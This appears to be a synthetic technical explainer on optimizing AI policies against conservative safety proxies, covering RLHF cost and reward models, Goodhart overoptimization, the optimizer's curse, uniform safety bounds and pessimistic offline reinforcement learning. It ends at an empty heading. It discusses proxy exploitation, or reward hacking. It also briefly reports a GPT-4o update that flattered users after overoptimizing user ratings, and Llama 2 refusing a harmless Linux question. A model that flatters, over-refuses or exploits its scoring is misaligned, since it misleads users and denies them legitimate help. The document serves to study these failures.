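# Optimizing against a conservative safety proxy: when the safety bound holds and when it is exploited

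## Safety proxies, conservative bounds and optimization pressure

A safety proxy is a measurable stand-in for harm. AI developers use one because training needs a score at every step, and they can't wait to see what harm each answer does in the world. In a typical case, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trained a small chatbot to be helpful while limiting the harm in its answers. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that scores how helpful an answer is. They used the harm judgments to train a cost model, a second network meant to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. They then trained the chatbot to increase its reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

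The chatbot in this case is the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which a system chooses its actions or responses. True harm is what the designers want to limit but cannot measure during training. The cost model is the safety proxy. It learned its scores from a finite set of human judgments, so it tracks true harm fairly well on answers like the ones people judged but may be wrong on others. But training changes which answers the chatbot gives.

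A cautious designer therefore adds a margin. A conservative bound is a safety proxy that overstates harm, or understates value, where its estimate is uncertain. One way to build such a bound is to add a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated harm. Dai and colleagues use a simpler margin, adding a constant to the average cost before comparing it with zero. If the bound is at least as high as true harm for every prompt and response, then any policy that keeps the bound under a limit also keeps true harm under it, however hard the policy has been optimized. But the evidence for a bound covers only the prompts and responses in the data, and a policy moves beyond those during training.

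### Penalty, constraint or filter

Developers can use the proxy as a penalty or as a constraint during training. With a penalty, the policy maximizes the average of r(x, y) − λc(x, y), where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, c is the proxy's harm score and λ is a fixed weight on harm. A large enough gain in reward can then offset any amount of measured harm. With a constraint, the policy maximizes average r while keeping average c at or below a limit. *Safe RLHF* uses a constraint and adjusts the weight on c automatically during training.

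A filter uses the proxy to score each finished draft for harm and releases only drafts that score below a threshold. If the system refuses whenever a draft fails, the filter can only reduce the harm that gets through. This no longer holds if the system redrafts until something passes, because it is then searching for drafts with low harm scores, and those include harmful drafts that the proxy has scored low by mistake.

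### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Much of the evidence about optimized proxies comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned raw language models into assistants. OpenAI described its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from every pair in a ranking to score the preferred answer higher. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores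 higher. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time.

In the last step the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers likelier. OpenAI also charged the policy for drifting away from the imitation-trained model, which serves as the reference policy, the trusted starting point. The policy maximized the average of

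r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of drift. The average of that log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales. If two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one by a single point, then with β = 0.1 the overrated answer becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times likelier than the other. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference on average, but it doesn't depend on whether a high score is correct.

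Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Lambert also considers rewards that a program can verify, such as a passed test, much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. A learned harm score is a kind of learned reward model, so the same concern applies to it.

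PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are both on-policy methods, which means the policy trains on answers produced by itself or a very recent version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that uses fewer training resources. PPO needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each with the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

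Off-policy methods learn from responses that the current policy did not generate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best known of these methods for language models, DPO, which takes a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or new samples. In on-policy training, the safety proxy scores new answers at every step, and the next update reinforces any that it overrates. DPO doesn't test answers against a separate proxy, but its policy can still drift toward answers that the preference pairs don't cover. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimization in DPO too, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

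Offline reinforcement learning relies entirely on old data. A system learns to act from logged interactions that another policy collected, such as a hospital's treatment records, without trying any actions itself. The data can correct its estimates of an action's value only for actions in the log. For other actions, as *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. Conservative bounds are a standard remedy, usually in the form of pessimism, which scores an option by the low end of its plausible value.

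### How hard is the search?

Optimization pressure is the intensity with which a search pushes on a proxy. The simplest search is best-of-n selection: draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. Its pressure has a formula. Place every possible answer on a scale u from 0 to 1 according to the share of reference answers that score no higher. A single draw is uniform on this scale, and the best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so

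KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Four candidates give 0.64 nats, 64 give 3.2, a thousand give 5.9, and it takes about 60,000 to reach 10.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even if the good output were always selected, the divergence would be only log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, where drawing the same text twice is very unlikely.

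In training, engineers estimate the KL divergence directly. They sample answers from the current policy, compute each answer's log-probability under that policy and under the reference policy, and average the difference. To give a sense of the unit, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that keeping only answers in a subset that the reference policy produces with probability p gives a KL divergence of −log p nats from that policy. A filter that accepts one draft in a thousand, with redrafting until one passes, therefore gives 6.9 nats, and 10 nats corresponds to accepting one draft in 22,000.

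KL distance is a poor measure for comparing methods. A policy can accumulate a large KL divergence through changes that don't affect any reward score. More worrying for safety, a targeted change can alter behavior a great deal within a small KL budget.

### Goodhart's law and the overoptimization curve

Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from Keith Hoskin in 1996.

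Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every optimized answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

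The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

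Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold-score curves turned down later and more gradually. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more. In this setup, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, but Gao and colleagues suspected that this result might depend on their settings.

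The study's clean curve appears only in averages over many prompts. On one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's highest-scoring answer among ten candidates was a sponge. Among a hundred, it was a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's but a gold score below the average answer's. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a gold score slightly better than the sponge's.

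Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy still raises the true score with every step, but only by a fraction of the apparent gain. That fraction is the variance of the truth divided by the proxy's variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

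*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that is off by the same constant on every answer. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so using it for best-of-n selection cannot cause a decline. Adding a flat safety margin to every harm score likewise leaves the ranking unchanged. The margin covers only underestimates of harm smaller than itself, and a hard search tends to end up at answers with larger ones.

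Later work confirms the rise and fall with bigger models and other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on checklist scores for medical answers. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It found that the best attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the gain by about 40%.

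### Exploited or useless

A conservative proxy can fail through exploitation, where the selected policy satisfies the proxy but its true harm exceeds the limit. Nobody has to intend this, because selecting for low scores is enough to cause it. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* of the same course that a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards in training. The offline tests looked good, but OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

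The opposite failure is a system that is safe because it does very little. Almost any cost model scores a refusal as harmless, so under a strict enough limit, refusing is the surest way to comply. Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model from Meta, refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Lambert attributes such refusals to an overly cautious period of development and notes that they soon faded.

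Reducing one of the two failures makes the other worse. A wider margin excludes more of the proxy's mistakes but also more useful answers, while a narrower one leaves more mistakes for the search to find. Developers need to know how strongly they can optimize a policy against a conservative proxy before true harm exceeds the limit, and how much usefulness they must give up to prevent that.

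## Why a bound that is right for each policy can fail for the policy it selects

Let H(π) be the true harm of policy π, C(π) the safety proxy's score for it, and L the limit on harm. Suppose C(π) ≥ H(π) for every policy the optimizer can reach. Then any policy that meets the proxy's limit satisfies

H(π) ≤ C(π) ≤ L,

so it meets the true limit as well, however the search found it.

The hard part is getting a proxy that is high enough for every policy. Developers build C from a finite sample, which may be unlucky, so they can only claim that the bound probably holds. A pointwise bound satisfies

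P(C(π) ≥ H(π)) ≥ 1 − δ for each π fixed in advance,

where δ is the failure probability and the randomness comes from the data. A uniform bound satisfies

P(C(π) ≥ H(π) for all π at once) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof above requires a uniform bound, one that holds for all policies at once. An ordinary confidence interval is pointwise, so its guarantee applies to a single policy chosen before seeing the data. An optimizer selects a policy using the proxy's scores, so its selection depends on the proxy's errors, and the pointwise guarantee may not hold for that policy.

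### A thousand candidates

Suppose a developer compares 1,000 policies using a bound that fails for each one independently 1% of the time. On average, the bound will fail for 10 of them, and it will almost certainly fail for at least one, since the chance of no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. This would matter little if the developer picked a policy at random, because the chance of picking a failure would still be 1%.

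Reward and harm often rise together. A chatbot that answers more requests in full is more helpful, but it also gives out more dangerous instructions. Suppose a developer has 1,000 policies and selects the one with the highest reward among those that pass the bound. The 100 policies with the highest reward all exceed the harm limit, and the other 900 are safe. If the bound has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each harmful policy, independently of the others, it rejects 99 of them on average. But if even one passes, the developer selects a harmful policy, because it has a higher reward than all the safe ones. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

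If the 100 harmful policies were instead scattered at random through the reward ranking, the winner would be harmful only about 0.1% of the time. The bound fails at the same rate in both cases, but when high reward goes with high harm, screening removes nearly all the top candidates and leaves those on which the bound failed.

The simplest fix is to require the bound for each policy to hold with higher probability. If the bound for each of K policies fails with probability δ/K, the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. With 1,000 candidate policies and an overall risk of 1%, each bound can fail with a probability of only 1 in 100,000.

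### The optimizer's curse

Selection also distorts estimates that have no limit or safety margin. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, because i has the highest estimate. The estimate for j is right on average, and j's true value is at least as high as i's. So the estimate for i is, on average, at least as high as i's true value, and usually higher.

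*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data.

When three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The expected disappointment, meaning the average amount by which the selected option's estimate exceeds its true value, is therefore also 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* traced the mistake to their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is selected 73% of the time. It falls to 0.21 at two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.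 Expected disappointment is therefore greatest when the options are nearly tied, as candidates from the same model often are.

*The Optimizer's Curse* proposes a Bayesian correction. If true values vary between options with variance τ² and the estimation errors have variance σ², the analyst moves each estimate toward the overall average, keeping only the fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from that average. When the two variances are equal, an estimate four points above average is reduced to two points above. If the assumed distributions are right, the corrected estimate is right on average even for the option selected, because it already accounts for all the data used in the selection.

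Like a flat safety margin, this correction doesn't change the ranking when every option has the same error variance. When the variances differ, it adjusts the noisier estimates more, so an option with a noisy estimate can lose first place.

No single correction is best in every case. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that cross-fitting, which selects and evaluates on separate parts of the data, did best when the options were similar. Resampling methods often had low error when the options differed moderately.

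### How the margin grows with the search

A safety margin has to cover the worst error among all the candidates. Let z₁, …, z_K be the amounts by which a harm estimate falls short of true harm for K candidates, each normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number λ,

E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log E[exp(λ max z)] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λz_k)] = (log K)/λ + λσ²/2.

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The next replaces the largest exponential with the sum of all of them, which is bigger. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K)/σ, which gives

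E[max z] ≤ σ√(2 log K).

That comes to 3.0 standard deviations for 100 candidates, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses this argument to bound how much the proxy can overrate the winner of a best-of-K search. It also shows that choosing the candidate the proxy scores highest, instead of the truly best one, lowers quality by at most twice that bound on average.

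A margin of that size covers the average worst error, but the worst error in some searches is larger. At 3.0 standard deviations, about 11% of searches over 100 candidates still contain a candidate whose error exceeds the margin. A margin of σ√(2 log(K/δ)) keeps this risk below δ. For a δ of 1%, that margin is 4.3 standard deviations for 100 candidates, 5.3 for 10,000 and 6.1 for a million, compared with 2.3 for a pointwise 99% bound.

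Increasing the number of candidates from a hundred to a million multiplies the margin by less than two, which is fairly good news for a developer who samples candidates and picks one.

The derivation does not require the candidates' errors to be independent. If they are correlated, the margin still works but may be wider than necessary. In the extreme case, all 1,000 policies in the earlier example share one error. The expected number of failures is still 10, but there are none 99% of the time and 1,000 the rest of the time. A margin of 2.3 standard deviations would then be enough for 99% confidence. But when the shared error occurs, it affects every candidate, and averaging several scorers won't remove an error common to all of them.

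The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters much more. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t units falls only as 1/t³. The margin then has to be K^(1/3) units to bring the expected number of failures among K candidates down to one. That is about 5 units for 100 candidates, 22 for 10,000 and 100 for a million.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines how optimizing the measure hard affects the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They assumed that the gap is independent of the goal.

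*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. In its first case, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance. Among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When c = 0, this is the same fraction of the apparent gain as for independent noise. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 when c = 0 and 0.62 when c = 0.3. This case is called benign because the average goal keeps rising as m increases, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options shrinks to zero.

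In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls toward zero, its minimum. Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty fail.

### Errors that are not noise

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways optimization breaks a proxy. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. The optimizer's curse is an example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, using Bayesian inference.

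In the extremal form, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship in the data no longer holds. This can happen because the learned model is too simple. A straight line may fit the observed range well because the curvature there is slight, but selection then moves to where the curvature is large. It can also happen because the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. A harm proxy with that fault would be accurate on mild cases and too low on the worst ones.

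Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) give an example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. A treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose to a maximum close to 1, then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over doses from 0 to 1, fits a straight line through the origin. If the benefit peaks at a dose of 0.99, the line's typical error is about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the optimizer chooses a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum and the true benefit is zero.

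A margin based on sampling error would not help here, because with unlimited data the sampling error is zero and so is the margin. Splitting the data would not help either, because both halves give the same line. Bastani and colleagues prove that the problem can persist even when the model family includes the true model, if the fitting method shrinks uncertain coefficients toward zero, as most machine learning methods do in some way.

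They also tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where agencies have considered using predicted employment to assign people to cities. In the simulation, the chance of finding work depended on the person and on the city but not on the combination, so no assignment could raise total employment when every city was full. The team trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimized the placement of 1,000 more, and used the models to estimate the benefit, which came out as employment gains of around 60%. The evaluation method can therefore produce large estimated gains where none exist, though this does not show that real placement algorithms fail. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that the team found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies this way, and 35 of those used the same model they had optimized against.

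A cost model that is accurate and well calibrated on labeled answers is open to the same problem.

### Gradient search and neural policies

The formula with log K assumes that the search doesn't react to the errors. Best-of-n selection satisfies this because it draws all its candidates before using any scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that use earlier scores to propose each candidate, but only if, given the search's history so far, the next candidate's error is still centered on zero and its tails are no heavier than before. They exclude training in which that condition can fail as the policy changes.

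Gradient training can easily select a policy that violates the bound. Each step moves the policy in the direction that most improves the proxy's score, which combines real improvement with growing error. In a simple model, each policy is a vector x of length 1 in d dimensions, and the proxy's error is σg·x, where the entries of g are independent standard normal numbers. For any x fixed in advance, the error has standard deviation σ. The largest error is about σ√d, reached when x points along g. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 standard deviations. The error's gradient also points along g, so following it leads to this largest error, while random sampling would need roughly e⁵⁰⁰⁰ candidates to find an error that large.

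Counting policies doesn't make the formula usable. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, which gives a margin of roughly 150,000 standard deviations, and no useful policy would pass. Counting only the few thousand versions that a training run passes through gives a modest margin, but it isn't valid because each version depends on the proxy's scores for earlier ones.

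### Uniform bounds without counting

A uniform bound can rely on an assumption about the shape of the unknown function instead of on the number of policies. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) studies a setting in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The weights are unknown, but the data give a confidence set that contains them with probability at least 1 − δ. The method scores each policy by its worst value over all weights in the set. If the set contains the true weights, this score is a valid lower bound on the value of every policy at once.

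The width of the set is proportional to d^(1/p)√(8 log(d/δ)/n), where n is the number of observations and p describes the shape of the set. With 100 situations and 10 actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, but the formula does not include this number. The guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of those features; otherwise, the extremal failure returns.

The practical difference between pointwise and uniform bounds shows up in safe Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning things like robot controllers by trying one setting at a time. Each setting must perform above a safety threshold. The algorithm fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. It then tries only settings that it can certify using a lower bound, the estimate minus β standard deviations. The model's standard deviation describes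 uncertainty at one setting, while the safety argument needs the bound to hold at all settings and all steps. A standard choice that achieves this is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))),

where B limits the function's norm (roughly, how complex and wiggly it can be), R measures the noise, and γ is the most information that the observations so far could have provided about the function. The information term does the job that log K did for a finite list.

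Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, observed that the published implementations they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, typically setting β to 2, 3 or 4. They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with 10,000 data sets each. On average, the true function left the supposed uncertainty band at one or more points in about 27% of cases. They then ran the full algorithm 10,000 times on one function, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With a valid β, computed from the data for a 1% risk, it never tried an unsafe setting.

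The valid version used the function's true norm, which nobody would know in practice. When the team set B, the assumed norm, to 2.5 for a function whose true norm was 10, the algorithm broke the safety limit in 1,338 of 10,000 runs. With this false assumption, the uniform bound failed less often than the rule of thumb but still more than 13 times as often as guaranteed. Choosing a very large B isn't a good solution either, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify any new setting as safe.

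*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) notes that valid bounds are only slightly wider than common rules of thumb in numerical experiments, so using them sacrifices little in those cases. The obstacle is B, which engineers cannot currently derive from what they know about a real system. Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose a safety check that needs only limits on the noise and on how fast performance can change between settings. Engineers can often judge both from experience, and if the limits are correct, every setting the algorithm tries is certain to be safe. It is hard to see what could serve as the limit on change for a chatbot, where changing one word can turn a harmless answer into a dangerous one.

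### What a valid bound costs

A bound can be valid everywhere and still lead to a poor policy, so it helps to know how much value pessimism gives up. Let V(π) be a policy's true value and V̂(π) a pessimistic estimate that is never above it. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one with the highest pessimistic estimate. The loss from choosing π̂ splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

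The middle part is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the last part is zero or negative because the estimate is pessimistic. As Li and colleagues conclude,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*).

The loss is at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of the best policy, π*. If the designer gets the pessimistic value by subtracting a margin from an ordinary estimate, and the margin is at least as large as the estimate's error, the loss is at most twice the margin at π*. The estimate can be far too low for every other policy without weakening this guarantee.

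Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a bound on the loss that holds for any proxy, pessimistic or not. The bound has two terms. The first is small if the proxy doesn't score at least one good policy much too low. The second is the largest overestimate for any policy, so a single badly overrated policy can make it large. A method that doesn't correct its estimates for uncertainty therefore needs informative data about every policy, which Buckman and colleagues argue real tasks rarely provide. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so an overrated policy that gets selected will usually be bad. Even unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy may not prevent this, because such data contain little information about the alternatives.

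For safety, the proxy must not understate harm at the policy the search selects. Nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, so developers need either a uniform bound or fresh test data collected after the search ends. By then the policy is fixed, so a pointwise bound is enough. To be useful, the proxy must also be reasonably tight on at least one good policy.

Suppose the limit is five harmful answers per 10,000, and a very helpful policy gives three. A proxy that overstates the policy's harm by one accepts it, but a proxy that overstates it by three gives a score of six and rejects the policy, although it is safe. An extremely conservative bound can be valid and still reject every policy except one that always refuses.

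## Pessimistic value estimates in offline reinforcement learning

Pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning try to build a bound that is both valid and useful from a fixed log of past decisions.

Each entry in the log has the form (s, a, r, s′). In state s, such as a patient's condition, the behavior policy (here, the doctors on duty) took action a, earned reward r and reached state s′. From these entries most methods learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy π afterward. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

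r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. It alternates this update with changes to the policy that favor actions with higher Q-values.

The problem comes from the second term of the target, which uses Q at the action the new policy would take. If that action is missing from the log, its value is a guess. The policy then shifts toward the actions with the highest guesses, which tend to be overestimates, and the next update copies those overestimates into the values of earlier states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system would try the overrated action, receive less reward than predicted and lower the estimate. With a fixed log, it can't try the action, so the estimate stays too high. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result, in which Q-values keep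 growing throughout training while the policy's actual performance collapses.

### Two actions, then ten thousand

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that the problem exists even with a single decision. Suppose each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The average of n observations then has a standard error of 1/√n, and a simple pessimistic rule subtracts this from the average. An action with 1,000 observations and an average of 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57. An action with four observations and an average of 0.9 scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the action with 1,000 observations, while a greedy rule, which compares the raw averages, picks the one with four.

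This penalty is too small when there are many rarely tried actions. Suppose the log contains the same common action and 10,000 others, each with four observations and a true mean of 0.2. By luck, about 410 of them will score above 0.57 after the penalty, and the highest average will typically be almost four standard errors too high. Here too the margin has to grow with the number of candidates. For k actions, *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) multiplies 1/√n by √(2 log(k/δ)), which is 5.26 with 10,001 actions and a failure probability δ of 1%.

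| Penalty | Score of the common action | Typical score of the best rare action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 2.1 | Rare action, true mean 0.2 |
| 1/√n | 0.57 | 1.6 | Rare action, true mean 0.2 |
| 5.26/√n | 0.43 | −0.5 | Common action |

The larger penalty also keeps good actions from being chosen. A rare action with a true mean of 1.5 would need about 25 observations before its typical score passed that of the common action.

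### Pessimistic value iteration

When decisions follow one another, an overestimate at a late step spreads to the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues therefore apply a penalty at every step, in an algorithm they call pessimistic value iteration. It handles episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and works backward from the end, where the remaining value is zero. At each step h, it does four things:

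1. For every state and action, it uses the log to estimate the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. This estimate is the backup, B̂ₕ(s, a).
2. It computes an uncertainty penalty, Γₕ(s, a), which is large where the log has little relevant data.
3. It sets Q̂ₕ(s, a) = B̂ₕ(s, a) − Γₕ(s, a), and clips the result to lie between zero and H − h + 1, the most reward still available.
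4. It picks the action with the highest Q̂ₕ in each state and passes that value back to step h − 1.

A penalty on an action also lowers the estimated values of earlier actions that lead to it. Suppose one first move leads to a state where the only action is the well-documented one from the earlier example, and another leads to a state where the only action has four observations. The first state has a value of 0.57 and the second has a value of 0.40. If the first moves are otherwise equal, the policy takes the one that leads to the well-documented state.

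The guarantee requires a valid penalty. With probability at least 1 − ξ, Γₕ(s, a) must be at least as large as the error in the backup for all states, actions and steps at once, which makes it a uniform bound. Jin and colleagues then prove that the policy's loss, compared with the optimal policy π*, is at most

2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)].

As with a single choice, the loss is at most twice the margin at the best policy. Here, that margin is the sum of the penalties over the steps the policy would take. If the penalty is 0.03 at each of ten steps, the loss is at most 0.6 out of a possible 10.

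For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, the paper gives an explicit penalty:

Γ(s, a) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

Here φ is the feature vector of the state-action pair, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the log. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty is β/√(n + 1), nearly the same as in the two-action example. Pessimism subtracts the same quantity that online algorithms add to their estimates as an exploration bonus. With K logged episodes that cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. No method can improve on the general bound for linear problems by more than factors of d and H.

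### What the data and the model must satisfy

The first requirement is coverage, meaning how well the log contains the situations and actions that a policy produces. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, measure it with the smallest number C^π for which

d^π(s, a) ≤ C^π μ(s, a)

at every state and action, where d^π is the frequency with which policy π visits the pair and μ is its frequency in the data. Older theorems required a finite C^π for every policy. Pessimistic methods need it only for one good policy, usually the optimal one.

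Even that can be demanding over a long sequence. Suppose the behavior policy takes the best action 10% of the time, and each later state can be reached only by taking the best action at every earlier step. After ten steps, C^π is 10 billion. If the log never contains some action that the good policy needs, C^π is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains that no amount of data then guarantees improvement without further assumptions.

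The model must also be able to represent the values it estimates. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) list two standard conditions in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Realizability means that the model's function class contains a good approximation to the value function of every policy under consideration. Completeness means that applying the Bellman backup to any function in the class gives a function close to one in the class. A class can satisfy realizability but not completeness, because it may lack the intermediate functions that training produces.

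Finally, pessimism by penalty needs a valid measure of uncertainty, which is hardest to get with deep networks. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that valid measures are hard to obtain for nonlinear models and that existing heuristics have proved unreliable in experiments. Steier warns that applying the linear theorems to arbitrary deep-network features violates realizability and can give misleading confidence. Steier also lists offline learning with a wrong model class among the field's poorly understood problems, and recommends checking whether backup errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task and not deploying a policy when estimated coverage is poor.

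Xie and colleagues score a whole policy by its worst plausible value, as the confidence-set method for linear rewards does, instead of penalizing individual actions. This value is the lowest starting-state value among all the value functions consistent with the log. Penalties on individual actions can add up to an estimate that is too low, because no single plausible world would be that bad everywhere at once. For linear problems with few actions, the new method reduces the data needed by a factor of about d. Its most general version is too slow to run, but the paper also gives a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

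### Is pessimism the best rule?

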